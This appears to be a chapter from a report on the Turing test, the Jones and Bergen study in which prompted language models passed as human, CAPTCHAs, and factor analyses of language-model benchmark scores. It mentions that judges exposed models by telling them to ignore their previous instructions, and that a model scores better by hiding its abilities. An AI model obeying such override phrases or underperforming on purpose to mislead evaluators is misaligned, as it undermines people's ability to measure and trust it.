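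## The Turing test and fluent language models

Chess and driving each test one skill, and a machine can be very good at either but useless for anything else. In 1950 the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing wanted a test that could cover nearly every mental skill. He chose conversation because people can talk about almost anything.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts from a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of the questioner's sight and answer typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the questioner, and the questioner has to say which is which. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the questioner would guess wrong as often as before. He proposes this question in place of "Can machines think?", which he considers too meaningless to discuss.

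Turing argued that questions and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. The sample answer to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100, as a person's might be. He deliberately left out physical skill because he didn't want to penalise a machine for losing beauty contests. Contestants may boast about their strength, but the questioner can't ask for a demonstration. A perfect pass therefore wouldn't show whether a machine could cook or fix a tap, and any claim based on the test that one capability unlocks the rest covers only what people can do by typing.

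Turing also forecast that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. Many later contests treated those figures as the pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that they are only part of the forecast, and that the test itself can be as long and as strict as one likes. In 1952 Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed the full version.

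### What would a pass prove?

Nobody can question a machine about everything, so the test relies on a sample. In *Can Machines Think?* (2004, first published in 1985), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this by comparing it with a quick test for great cities. A city passes if, on a random day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French dish of pike dumplings for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a place that offers all of them almost certainly offers thousands of other things. Dennett argued that, similarly, nothing could win Turing's game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He called this the *quick-probe assumption*.

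He also saw that a small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, some athletes and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on LessWrong, applies this to machines. If engineers built a program to track rats and it unexpectedly passed a Turing test, that would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But everyone in AI has heard of the test, so the essay predicted that the first machines to pass would be built for that purpose, and that their success would be much weaker evidence.

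The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass the Turing test with no intelligence at all. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the one with the judge and sends its next line. The machine would talk like a person, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

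No one could build this machine. By Shannon's estimate, English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so four messages of 40 characters from the judge could take about

$$2^{4 \times 40} = 2^{160} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{48}$$

different forms, or about a hundredth of the number of atoms in the Earth. An hour's talk would need incomparably more. Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because his point was that the same behaviour can have very different causes. That matters to a philosopher defining intelligence, but a forecaster cares about machines that somebody could build. Even so, one feature of Block's machine bears on forecasting. It has nothing to say once the hour is up, so perfect performance over a short conversation doesn't logically guarantee anything about a longer one.

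In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French raised the opposite worry, that the test was too hard. He accepted that a machine able to pass would be intelligent, but argued that only something that had lived as people live could pass. In his parable, the inhabitants of a Nordic island know no flying animals except seagulls. Their philosophers agree to count a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, a test that both helicopters and bats fail.

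French proposed questions that draw on associations people pick up without noticing. A contestant might rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as hiding places. The judge asks a sample of people beforehand, then identifies as human the contestant whose ratings are closer to the average. A computer can't look up "Flugly", and French thought it could never acquire the associations that make the word sound cuddly. Ten years later, in *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) still held that no computer without human experience could pass a rigorous test.

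Turney (2002), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer could get these associations from text. His program counted how often words appeared together on 350 million web pages and used the counts to answer such questions. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, a rejoinder from French's side, reported that the program failed on even simple examples because it ignored context and how words relate to each other. The program was crude, but the two sides had identified a question that better programs could settle, which was how much of what people learn from experience a machine can learn from text.

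### The three-party experiment

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, offered money for the most human-like program, but judges easily exposed the entrants. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at an event in Britain by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge.

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played four rounds as a judge and four as the human contestant. The judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. The 1,023 games that counted had a median length of eight messages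 and 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two sets of instructions. In the minimal version, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and supplied the rules and some recent news. In the *persona* version, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. They also entered ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could recognise a weak opponent.

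The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. A judge who can't tell the two apart would do so 50% of the time.

| System | Instructions | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | – |
| GPT-5 | persona | – | – | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | minimal | 26.4% | 47.1% | – |
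| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 27.7% | 42.1% | – |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 18.3% | 27.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 16.7% | 25.4% | – |

With the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people. A replication with 205 new Prolific participants used 15-minute games, and participants had to use the full time. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The rate at which judges picked Llama as the human fell from 64.7% to 55.6% in the longer games. This may mean that more time helps judges a little, but a drop of that size could also be chance.

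Other tests give mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish in which judges got 17 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, with three undecided. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges do noticeably better than chance. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They correctly identified bots 60% of the time.

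Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, found the opposite of Jones and Bergen. They set no time limit and excluded computer science and philosophy students as judges. Of 37 judges, 36 identified the machine, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges got it right, about what guessing would give.

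Temtsin and colleagues attribute the success of models in earlier studies to the five-minute limit, since their own games against the machine averaged 14 minutes. Jones and Bergen's longer games weaken that explanation, and neither team found that longer games made the verdicts significantly more accurate. The choice of model and its instructions probably better explain the difference in results. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language, in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes. In Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, did no better than ELIZA when given only minimal instructions.

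### Five minutes and unlimited questioning

GPT-4.5 passed as human in 73% of its games across both groups with the persona and in 36% without it. The model and its knowledge were the same, so the difference comes from its manner.

Judges mostly tested manner, too. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Some judges decided ELIZA was human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. One of the better reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something. A machine therefore benefits from hiding its abilities, so the result is a poor measure of them.

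Dennett's inference that passing a quick probe indicates broad ability held up better than this suggests. The LessWrong essay wrongly predicted that specially built systems would pass first. GPT-4.5 and Llama are general-purpose models that can do a great many other things with text. But Jones and Bergen chose the persona because it worked in this game, much as a small town might rent a Rembrandt to pass Dennett's test for a great city.

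The results also bear on French's claim. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, presumably because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Turney was therefore right that text can substitute for lived experience under ordinary questioning. But no judge polled people in advance and compared fifty ratings of made-up words, so the study did not test French's rigorous version.

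The formal argument that the Turing test is AI-complete requires the machine to answer correctly any question that people can answer, which a friendly chat doesn't test. A judge who wanted to test that would be an expert, ask hard questions in many fields, use tricks and take as long as necessary. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges tried these methods, though, and those who did may have been good judges anyway. Jones and Bergen suggest trying experts, cash rewards, practice with feedback and conversations of an hour or more.

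In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules give each judge two hours with each contestant. Even so, the test covers only what a contestant can show by typing in that time, whereas many jobs involve projects that take weeks.

### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs use Turing's idea for security. A program asks the questions and tries to determine whether the visitor is a person, which is why people often call the puzzles a "reverse Turing test", as *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes. Von Ahn and colleagues argued in 2003 that CAPTCHAs would be useful whether or not a program could solve them. If none could, the puzzles would keep bots out, and if someone wrote one that could, they would have solved a hard problem in AI.

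This is a modest claim, since breaking the puzzle would solve only the problem it contains. In 2014 Google reported that a neural network it had built to read house numbers in street photographs could also solve its hardest distorted-text puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. Reading distorted text had proved solvable and useful elsewhere, but the network could only read. Spammers could also get past the puzzles more easily by paying people to solve them, which broke the security without solving any AI problem.

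### What came with next-word prediction

Developers of language models start by training a network to predict the next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is small if the network considered that word likely and large if it didn't.

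Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Guessing the next word in a bilingual phrase book requires translation, and the last line of a worked sum is hard to predict without doing the arithmetic. A single training objective therefore rewards many skills, as long as they leave traces in text. Users can then use those skills by writing the start of a document whose natural continuation is the answer they want. This resembles a reduction in complexity theory, because it turns almost any task with a written question and answer into text prediction.

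Researchers used to build a separate system for each language task, such as spotting names or judging whether a review was favourable. That began to change in 2018, when Google released BERT, which needed only a little extra training for each new task. The standard tests of the time included GLUE, with nine language tasks, and SuperGLUE, with eight, ranging from reading comprehension to recognising paraphrases. According to *Beyond rating scales*, 20 models had beaten the human scores by September 2022.

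In 2020, GPT-3 could do many tasks from instructions or a few examples, without extra training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists fiction, press releases, jokes, technical manuals and computer code among the things it wrote quite well, and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that it suggested "a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence". In 2022, Tanya Goyal, Junyi Jessy Li and Greg Durrett found that readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of systems trained specially for summarising. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on extra code solved 29% at the first attempt in 2021, and GPT-4 solved 67% in 2023. General-purpose models also took over much of machine translation.

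Of all the cases from chess to driving, language models come closest to supporting the claim that one capability unlocks the rest. One model could summarise, translate and help with programming to some degree, so nobody had to build a separate system for each. But the spillover was limited to tasks that people do in writing, and even there developers had to add further training. GPT-3's successors learned from human ratings to follow instructions, and they got better at programming partly by practising on problems that software could mark.

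### Why fluency did not close every gap

GPT-4, released in 2023, could chat fluently for as long as anyone liked, but in METR's tests it could complete only software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. It also couldn't learn a job the way a new employee does. A model's network stays fixed after training, so what it learns in one conversation is missing from the next unless other software saves it and puts it back in. GPT-4's fluency also didn't help robots with physical tasks such as tidying a kitchen.

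There are four common explanations for this.

**Text leaves out much of what people know.** This explanation fits robots best. A cook can learn from a recipe to fold in the egg whites but not how hard to push, and most people couldn't put that into words. It also fits offices, where a lot depends on unwritten knowledge, such as which manager really makes the decisions. But the judges' failure with questions about human experience shows that text leaves out less than French supposed, as the models' success with the Winograd schemas had already suggested. Gaps in text also can't explain the trouble with long software tasks, because programs, their documentation and records of how people fixed them are all text, and there is a great deal of it.

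**Training rewards good performance on typical cases, not worst cases.** The formula above is an average. Suppose that on one word in 10,000 a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9. That adds $\ln(900)/10{,}000 \approx 0.0007$ to an average that is near 2 for large models, so training does little to correct the mistake, even though it may be one that deletes a customer's files.

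Such errors matter much more in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, it gets through eight steps without a mistake 92% of the time and through 100 steps only 37% of the time. Eight steps is about the length of a conversation in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, where judges often forgave mistakes or took them as a sign of a human. A model could therefore be fluent and still be unable to finish a day's work. The success of judges who typed nonsense supports the same conclusion, since such messages are rare in training text. The calculation overstates the failure rate, because models can notice some of their errors and go back. But it explains why progress on long tasks sped up once developers began training models on whether a whole task had succeeded, instead of only on the next word.

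**Models' abilities depend on training data and automatic checking.** Models improved fastest in software and mathematics, which have plenty of both. Differences in data probably also explain why their results are uneven in chess and between language pairs in translation. Robots lack the data, because nobody has recorded billions of hours of people's hands at work, and open-ended office work lacks automatic checking. Of the four explanations, this one fits the most cases.

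This explanation has weak points. Translation became very good even though programs had no reliable way to grade translations, so automatic checking isn't always necessary. It is also easy to claim afterwards that there was enough data, but hard to say in advance how much is enough. If the explanation is right, it is a reason to doubt that the remaining gaps will close together, because each would need its own examples or its own way of checking results. The main exception would be a system that needs far fewer examples to learn something new.

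**Fluency never required understanding.** On this view, people overrate anything that talks well. *AI and its consequences for the written word* argues that they reverse the old saying that what is dimly said is dimly thought, and conclude that what is clearly said is clearly thought, which doesn't follow. ELIZA's 23% success rate in the five-minute games supports this view, as does the effect of the persona. This tendency to overrate fluency is a good reason to discount a pass in a short Turing test.

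The view that language models lack understanding is much weaker as an explanation of the gaps in their abilities. The models can write a working program or translate a contract, which ELIZA couldn't, so becoming fluent required much more of them than ELIZA's tricks. The view also doesn't explain why models without understanding should be better at programming than at clicking buttons on a screen. Its defenders could say that understanding is whatever the models still lack, but then the explanation would fit any list of failures.

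### The gaps in late 2026

Models have come much closer to human performance on work that people do entirely on a computer and that a program can check. In METR's software tests, the length of the tasks that the best models finish half the time grew from a few minutes in 2023 to many hours by the spring of 2026. In 2025, models were still much worse at operating a computer by clicking.

Progress is harder to judge when someone has to read the result. Raters in the survey by Mertens and colleagues judged much of the models' office work usable without edits. This is a large improvement on GPT-3, but people still had to check all the work.

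Robots remain well behind, and the few chores they do well are ones their developers trained them for. Learning on the job has changed least. Developers give models longer working memories and software that saves notes between sessions, which helps them recall a customer's name or a project's rules. In most deployed systems, however, the model itself still doesn't get better with practice until its developers retrain it.

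## The general factor in language model benchmarks

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the benchmarks have little in common. For example, the models that answer the most graduate-level science questions correctly also tend to fix the most software bugs. If a single ability lies behind all the scores, anything that raises it should improve everything, as the spillover claim says. But other causes can produce the same pattern, and they lead to different forecasts for the tasks that models still can't do.

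### Spearman's g

Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people for more than a century. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on the rest. Researchers measure this tendency with a *correlation*. They rescale both sets of scores so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) above it, then multiply each person's two scores together and average the products. The result is 1 if the tests agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if people who do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

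Nearly all correlations between mental tests are positive. Spearman explained this with a single quantity, *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Separately designed sets of tests give values of *g* that correlate at more than 0.95, and *g* predicts school results and job performance.

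Krakauer separates the correlation among test scores from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that the mind has many small abilities and that each test draws on a sample of them. Scores on two tests would then correlate because the samples overlap. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities help one another grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Under either theory, test scores correlate without a general ability.

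### Components and factors

Researchers use two related methods to look for such a dimension. Suppose they test 100 models on ten benchmarks and standardise the scores, so that each benchmark has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1 and the total is 10. One of the methods, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If this first component has a variance of 6, it accounts for 60% of the total. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

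If every pair of $k$ benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

For ten benchmarks that is 55% when $r = 0.5$, and it falls to 10% when the benchmarks are unrelated.

*Factor analysis* starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. With one factor, a model's standardised score on benchmark $j$ is

$$z_j = \lambda_j\, g + u_j,$$

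where $g$ is the model's level on the general factor, $u_j$ is whatever affects only that benchmark, and the *loading* $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on $g$. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Analysts can add more factors, and they often report the first factor's share of *common variance*, the part of the variation that all the factors together account for. That share ignores anything specific to one benchmark, and it also depends on how many factors the analyst extracts. With only one, it is always 100%. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

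Many researchers use *parallel analysis* to decide how many factors to keep. They run the same calculation on a same-sized table of random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than those from the random table.

### One factor or several

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a study of 591 language models on twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, according to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). The general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a measure of its size). Krakauer says the factor explains about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac concluded that they had measured achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge, and found little evidence of an ability to handle new problems.

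Other early work found more than one factor. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues extracted three from 29 models and 27 tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) covers 60 models on 44 tasks and splits broad abilities into narrower ones, for example by separating long-document comprehension from the rest of language understanding. Zhu counts eight factors in that study and notes that the number depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data. Parallel analysis, one such rule, tends to keep few factors. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), it kept only one, which accounted for 75% of the total variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

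Language models' benchmark scores correlate nearly as strongly between subjects as within them. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written soon after Gemini 3's release in late 2025, applies principal component analysis to the benchmarks behind Epoch's index of AI ability. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

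The second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data, according to parallel analysis. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

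### How separate skills can look like one

Imagine ten skills that have nothing to do with each other. Each needs its own data and its own engineers, and work on one never helps another. Companies improve all ten every year, so a model's score on skill $j$ is

$$s_j = t + e_j,$$

where $t$ depends only on the release date and $e_j$ is how well that model's developers happened to do on that skill. Suppose that $t$ has a variance of 4 across the models in the sample, that each $e_j$ has a variance of 1, and that all of them are independent. The correlation between any two skills is then

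$$r = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8,$$

and by the earlier formula the first component accounts for $(1 + 9 \times 0.8)/10 = 82\%$ of the variance. Both figures are higher than Ilić and Gignac found, although these models have no general ability at all.

For models released on the same day, $t$ is the same and only the unrelated $e_j$ differ, so the correlation is zero. For models released over a short period, the correlation falls in between. If the shorter period reduces the variance of $t$ from 4 to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the first component's share of the variance drops to 55%.

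Epoch AI warns that including models of very different ability can raise the correlations it reports between benchmarks. The models in METR's time-horizon data range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that include only recent models.

### Removing size and date

Three recent studies tried to remove the effect of model size or release date from the correlations between benchmark scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used results for open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 and averaged 0.64. The first of five factors accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size explained nearly half of the differences between models on that factor.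 When Kearns predicted each score from model size and correlated only the prediction errors, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

Kearns then transformed the scores, because no score can go above 100% or much below chance, and fit a statistical model in which size influences the underlying abilities. The dominant factor disappeared, and the largest factor accounted for only 41%. He argues that the dominant factor had mostly reflected size. But the transformed scores gave almost the same result without size in the model, with factors of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation probably explains most of the change. When Zhu transformed a different set of scores in a similar way, the first factor's share rose.

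Krakauer analysed 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and for 77% after he subtracted each benchmark's upward trend over time. He also split the models by period, using four benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% for four models from the period starting in September 2024, when OpenAI and others began releasing models trained to reason at length. Krakauer takes the fall as a sign that models are specialising, though he says four models are too few to confirm it.

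If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, because so small a table always contains some accidental pattern. The 64% figure is therefore weak evidence of either specialisation or a general factor. Krakauer's benchmarks were also becoming too easy for the newest models by then, which left little variation to correlate. When he analysed the new and older models together, the first component's share was 93%, barely different from its share for the older models alone.

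He also reports that, once he subtracts the first component, the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks are mostly negative and average −0.24. The subtraction itself produces nearly all of this negative correlation, though he reads it as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. When the weights are about equal, each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark must be offset by low ones on others. Pure noise would give an average of about −0.25. The pairs that remained positively correlated, such as hard mathematics and hard science questions (0.59), are more informative.

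Zhu's study is the most careful of the three. It uses a copy, dated 6 July 2026, of a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Zhu wrote down his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or multi-step tasks done with software tools. Complete results were available for 96 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between configurations on that factor.

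After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%. The drop was just under the 15 points he had set in advance as a meaningful effect, and its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When he kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

| Study | Sample | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
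| Kearns | open models, 19 tasks | size | average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | date | first component | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | date | first factor, share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

If the imaginary example explained everything, removing the date would leave no correlation. In all three studies a good deal remains, so something else also makes models good or bad across benchmarks. It could be a general ability, or it could be money, since a rich company can afford better data for every skill at once. Zhu also controlled for the computing power used in training for the 58 models where he knew it, and this did not reduce the factor further, but nobody outside the companies has comparable figures for spending on data and staff.

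Subtracting the trend over time can also remove too much. If models have a general ability that has grown steadily, the subtraction removes most of that growth along with any coincidence. The adjusted figures show how much the benchmarks agree about models from the same period, which is useful to someone choosing between those models, but they can't show why models improved from one year to the next.

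### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the *deep* world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the *contingent* world, models can have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely unrelated work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

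AlphaGo fits the contingent world, and the range of skills that came with next-word prediction fits the deep one.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts for unsolved tasks. In the deep world, these tasks differ only in how much of the ability they require. As models improve, they solve the tasks in order of difficulty, without anyone working on each one individually, and they solve tasks of similar difficulty at about the same time. In the contingent world, models solve a task once somebody has paid for the data and training it needs. Tasks that few customers want done, or for which data is hard to collect, could stay unsolved for years after models have mastered tasks that look harder.

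Even in the contingent world, all of the tasks rely on the same few companies continuing to invest, so a fall in investment would delay them all together. Epoch AI expects abilities in that world to keep improving across the board, but only for as long as growth pays for the work, because "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

The article treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But it concedes that a second component barely distinguishable from random noise is compatible with a mostly deep world. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. A company that could improve every skill at once would have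 less reason to pay for these. Even this evidence isn't conclusive, because specialised training may also improve other skills.

Work on one skill most likely helps some others but not all, so the useful question is how far the help extends, especially to tasks that nobody has trained for.

### What would tell them apart

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that tests something unusual, which developers have not prepared for, and checking whether it correlates with the general component. In the deep world, the two should correlate. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual. Benchmarks that leading models fail also attract more attention than those they pass easily, so the well-known unusual tests are a biased sample.

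Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this check. They gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests used on people: completing a pattern in a grid of figures (Raven's matrices), finding hidden tokens without searching the same box twice, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the image version of the pattern test alone.

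With ten models, the true correlation behind that 0.09 could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models also did much better when the same kinds of problem came as text, and the best of them matched or beat the people in the study. The low correlation may therefore reflect how well each model reads images more than how well it reasons. But the ability to read images still varies separately from the rest, which counts against the purest version of the deep explanation.

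Another test is whether one number per model is enough to predict scores on a benchmark that wasn't used to calculate it. Zhu set aside each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the differences between models. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, a small improvement but clearly larger than chance. The three factors did better with both kinds of linear method Zhu tried, which were the most accurate, but the average did better with two methods based on decision trees.

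So one number is most of what you need to predict a model's score on a familiar kind of benchmark, and a little more information helps. A mixture of the two worlds would produce this pattern, but so can the contingent world if every company works on the same skills. Zhu's method also learned from other models' scores on the benchmark he was predicting, so it can't estimate scores on a benchmark no model has been tested on.

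An experiment on transfer would separate the explanations more directly. A developer could take two copies of one model, give one extra training in a single skill, such as bookkeeping, and test both on unrelated skills. In the deep world, the trained copy would improve on everything, roughly in proportion to how much each task depends on the general ability. In the contingent world, only its bookkeeping would improve. Unlike a comparison of released models, the experiment changes one thing at a time. The evidence from chess suggests that transfer can be weak, since an older model with suitable training data plays better than far more capable successors, though chess is an unusually self-contained skill.

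### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the general factor to build a scale on which anyone can compare models released years apart. Single benchmarks are no good for this, because older models score near zero on the hard ones and newer models score near 100% on the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks by assuming that each model $m$ has one capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

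$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability $C$ equals a benchmark's difficulty $D$ should score 50%. The slope $\alpha$ is how sharply the score changes around that point. For a benchmark of difficulty 145.4, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% if the slope is 0.08 and 72% if it is 0.21. Epoch AI fits $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ to all the known scores together, without using release dates or computing power. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

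Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They say that a single number can't really capture what a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a test of fixing real software bugs and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

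The index works well as a summary, but its good fit is not evidence for the deep explanation, because the ten unrelated skills in the imaginary example would also fit a single scale well, as long as the models came from many different years.

### Adding people to the scale

A factor computed only from models can't be used to predict whether the last gaps between models and people will close. Most people solve nearly all of the abstract visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmarks, but people without scientific training do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, doing well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. A single score per test-taker therefore can't rank these people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

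An extension of Epoch's index, dated the end of August 2026, therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker. The test-takers are the models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark depends on the four abilities to different degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

| Ability | Benchmarks that depend on it most | Best models compared with people |
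|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, judging simple physical scenes | probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | graduate-level science, advanced mathematics | above every group |
| Agentic work | remote freelance jobs, large programming tasks | about level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | reading and general-knowledge tests from before 2024 | unknown, since nobody has run current models on them |

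On one set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 95% and experts in the relevant field scored 81%. The researchers who built the extension think this mainly shows that the models remember facts from across a whole subject, which few people can do. They are cautious about inferring any skill at research. If recent trends continue, they expect models to pass individual experts on abstract puzzles in 2027 and the strongest human groups in 2028. The data ends before the major releases of September 2026.

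The choice of four abilities depends on the builders' assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without extra assumptions different runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even so, four of the ten final runs placed people differently. In those runs the best models were below average adults on abstract puzzles but about to overtake every group of people in agentic work.

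Still, the four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one ability did. A dimension that describes well how models differ from one another can therefore describe poorly how they differ from people. A model can score much higher on the general factor without getting closer to people on the tasks where it is weakest.

### Tasks that no model can do yet

A general factor can only come from tasks on which models differ. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the standard deviation of its scores is zero, so its correlation with any other benchmark is undefined and the analyst has to leave it out. The same is true of a benchmark on which every model scores perfectly, so the factor describes only the tasks in between.

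Benchmark designers narrow the selection further. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that they choose questions that separate today's leading models from each other and from models expected soon. A test that every model fails is little use for ranking them, so developers and leaderboards have little reason to run it. Epoch's index also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

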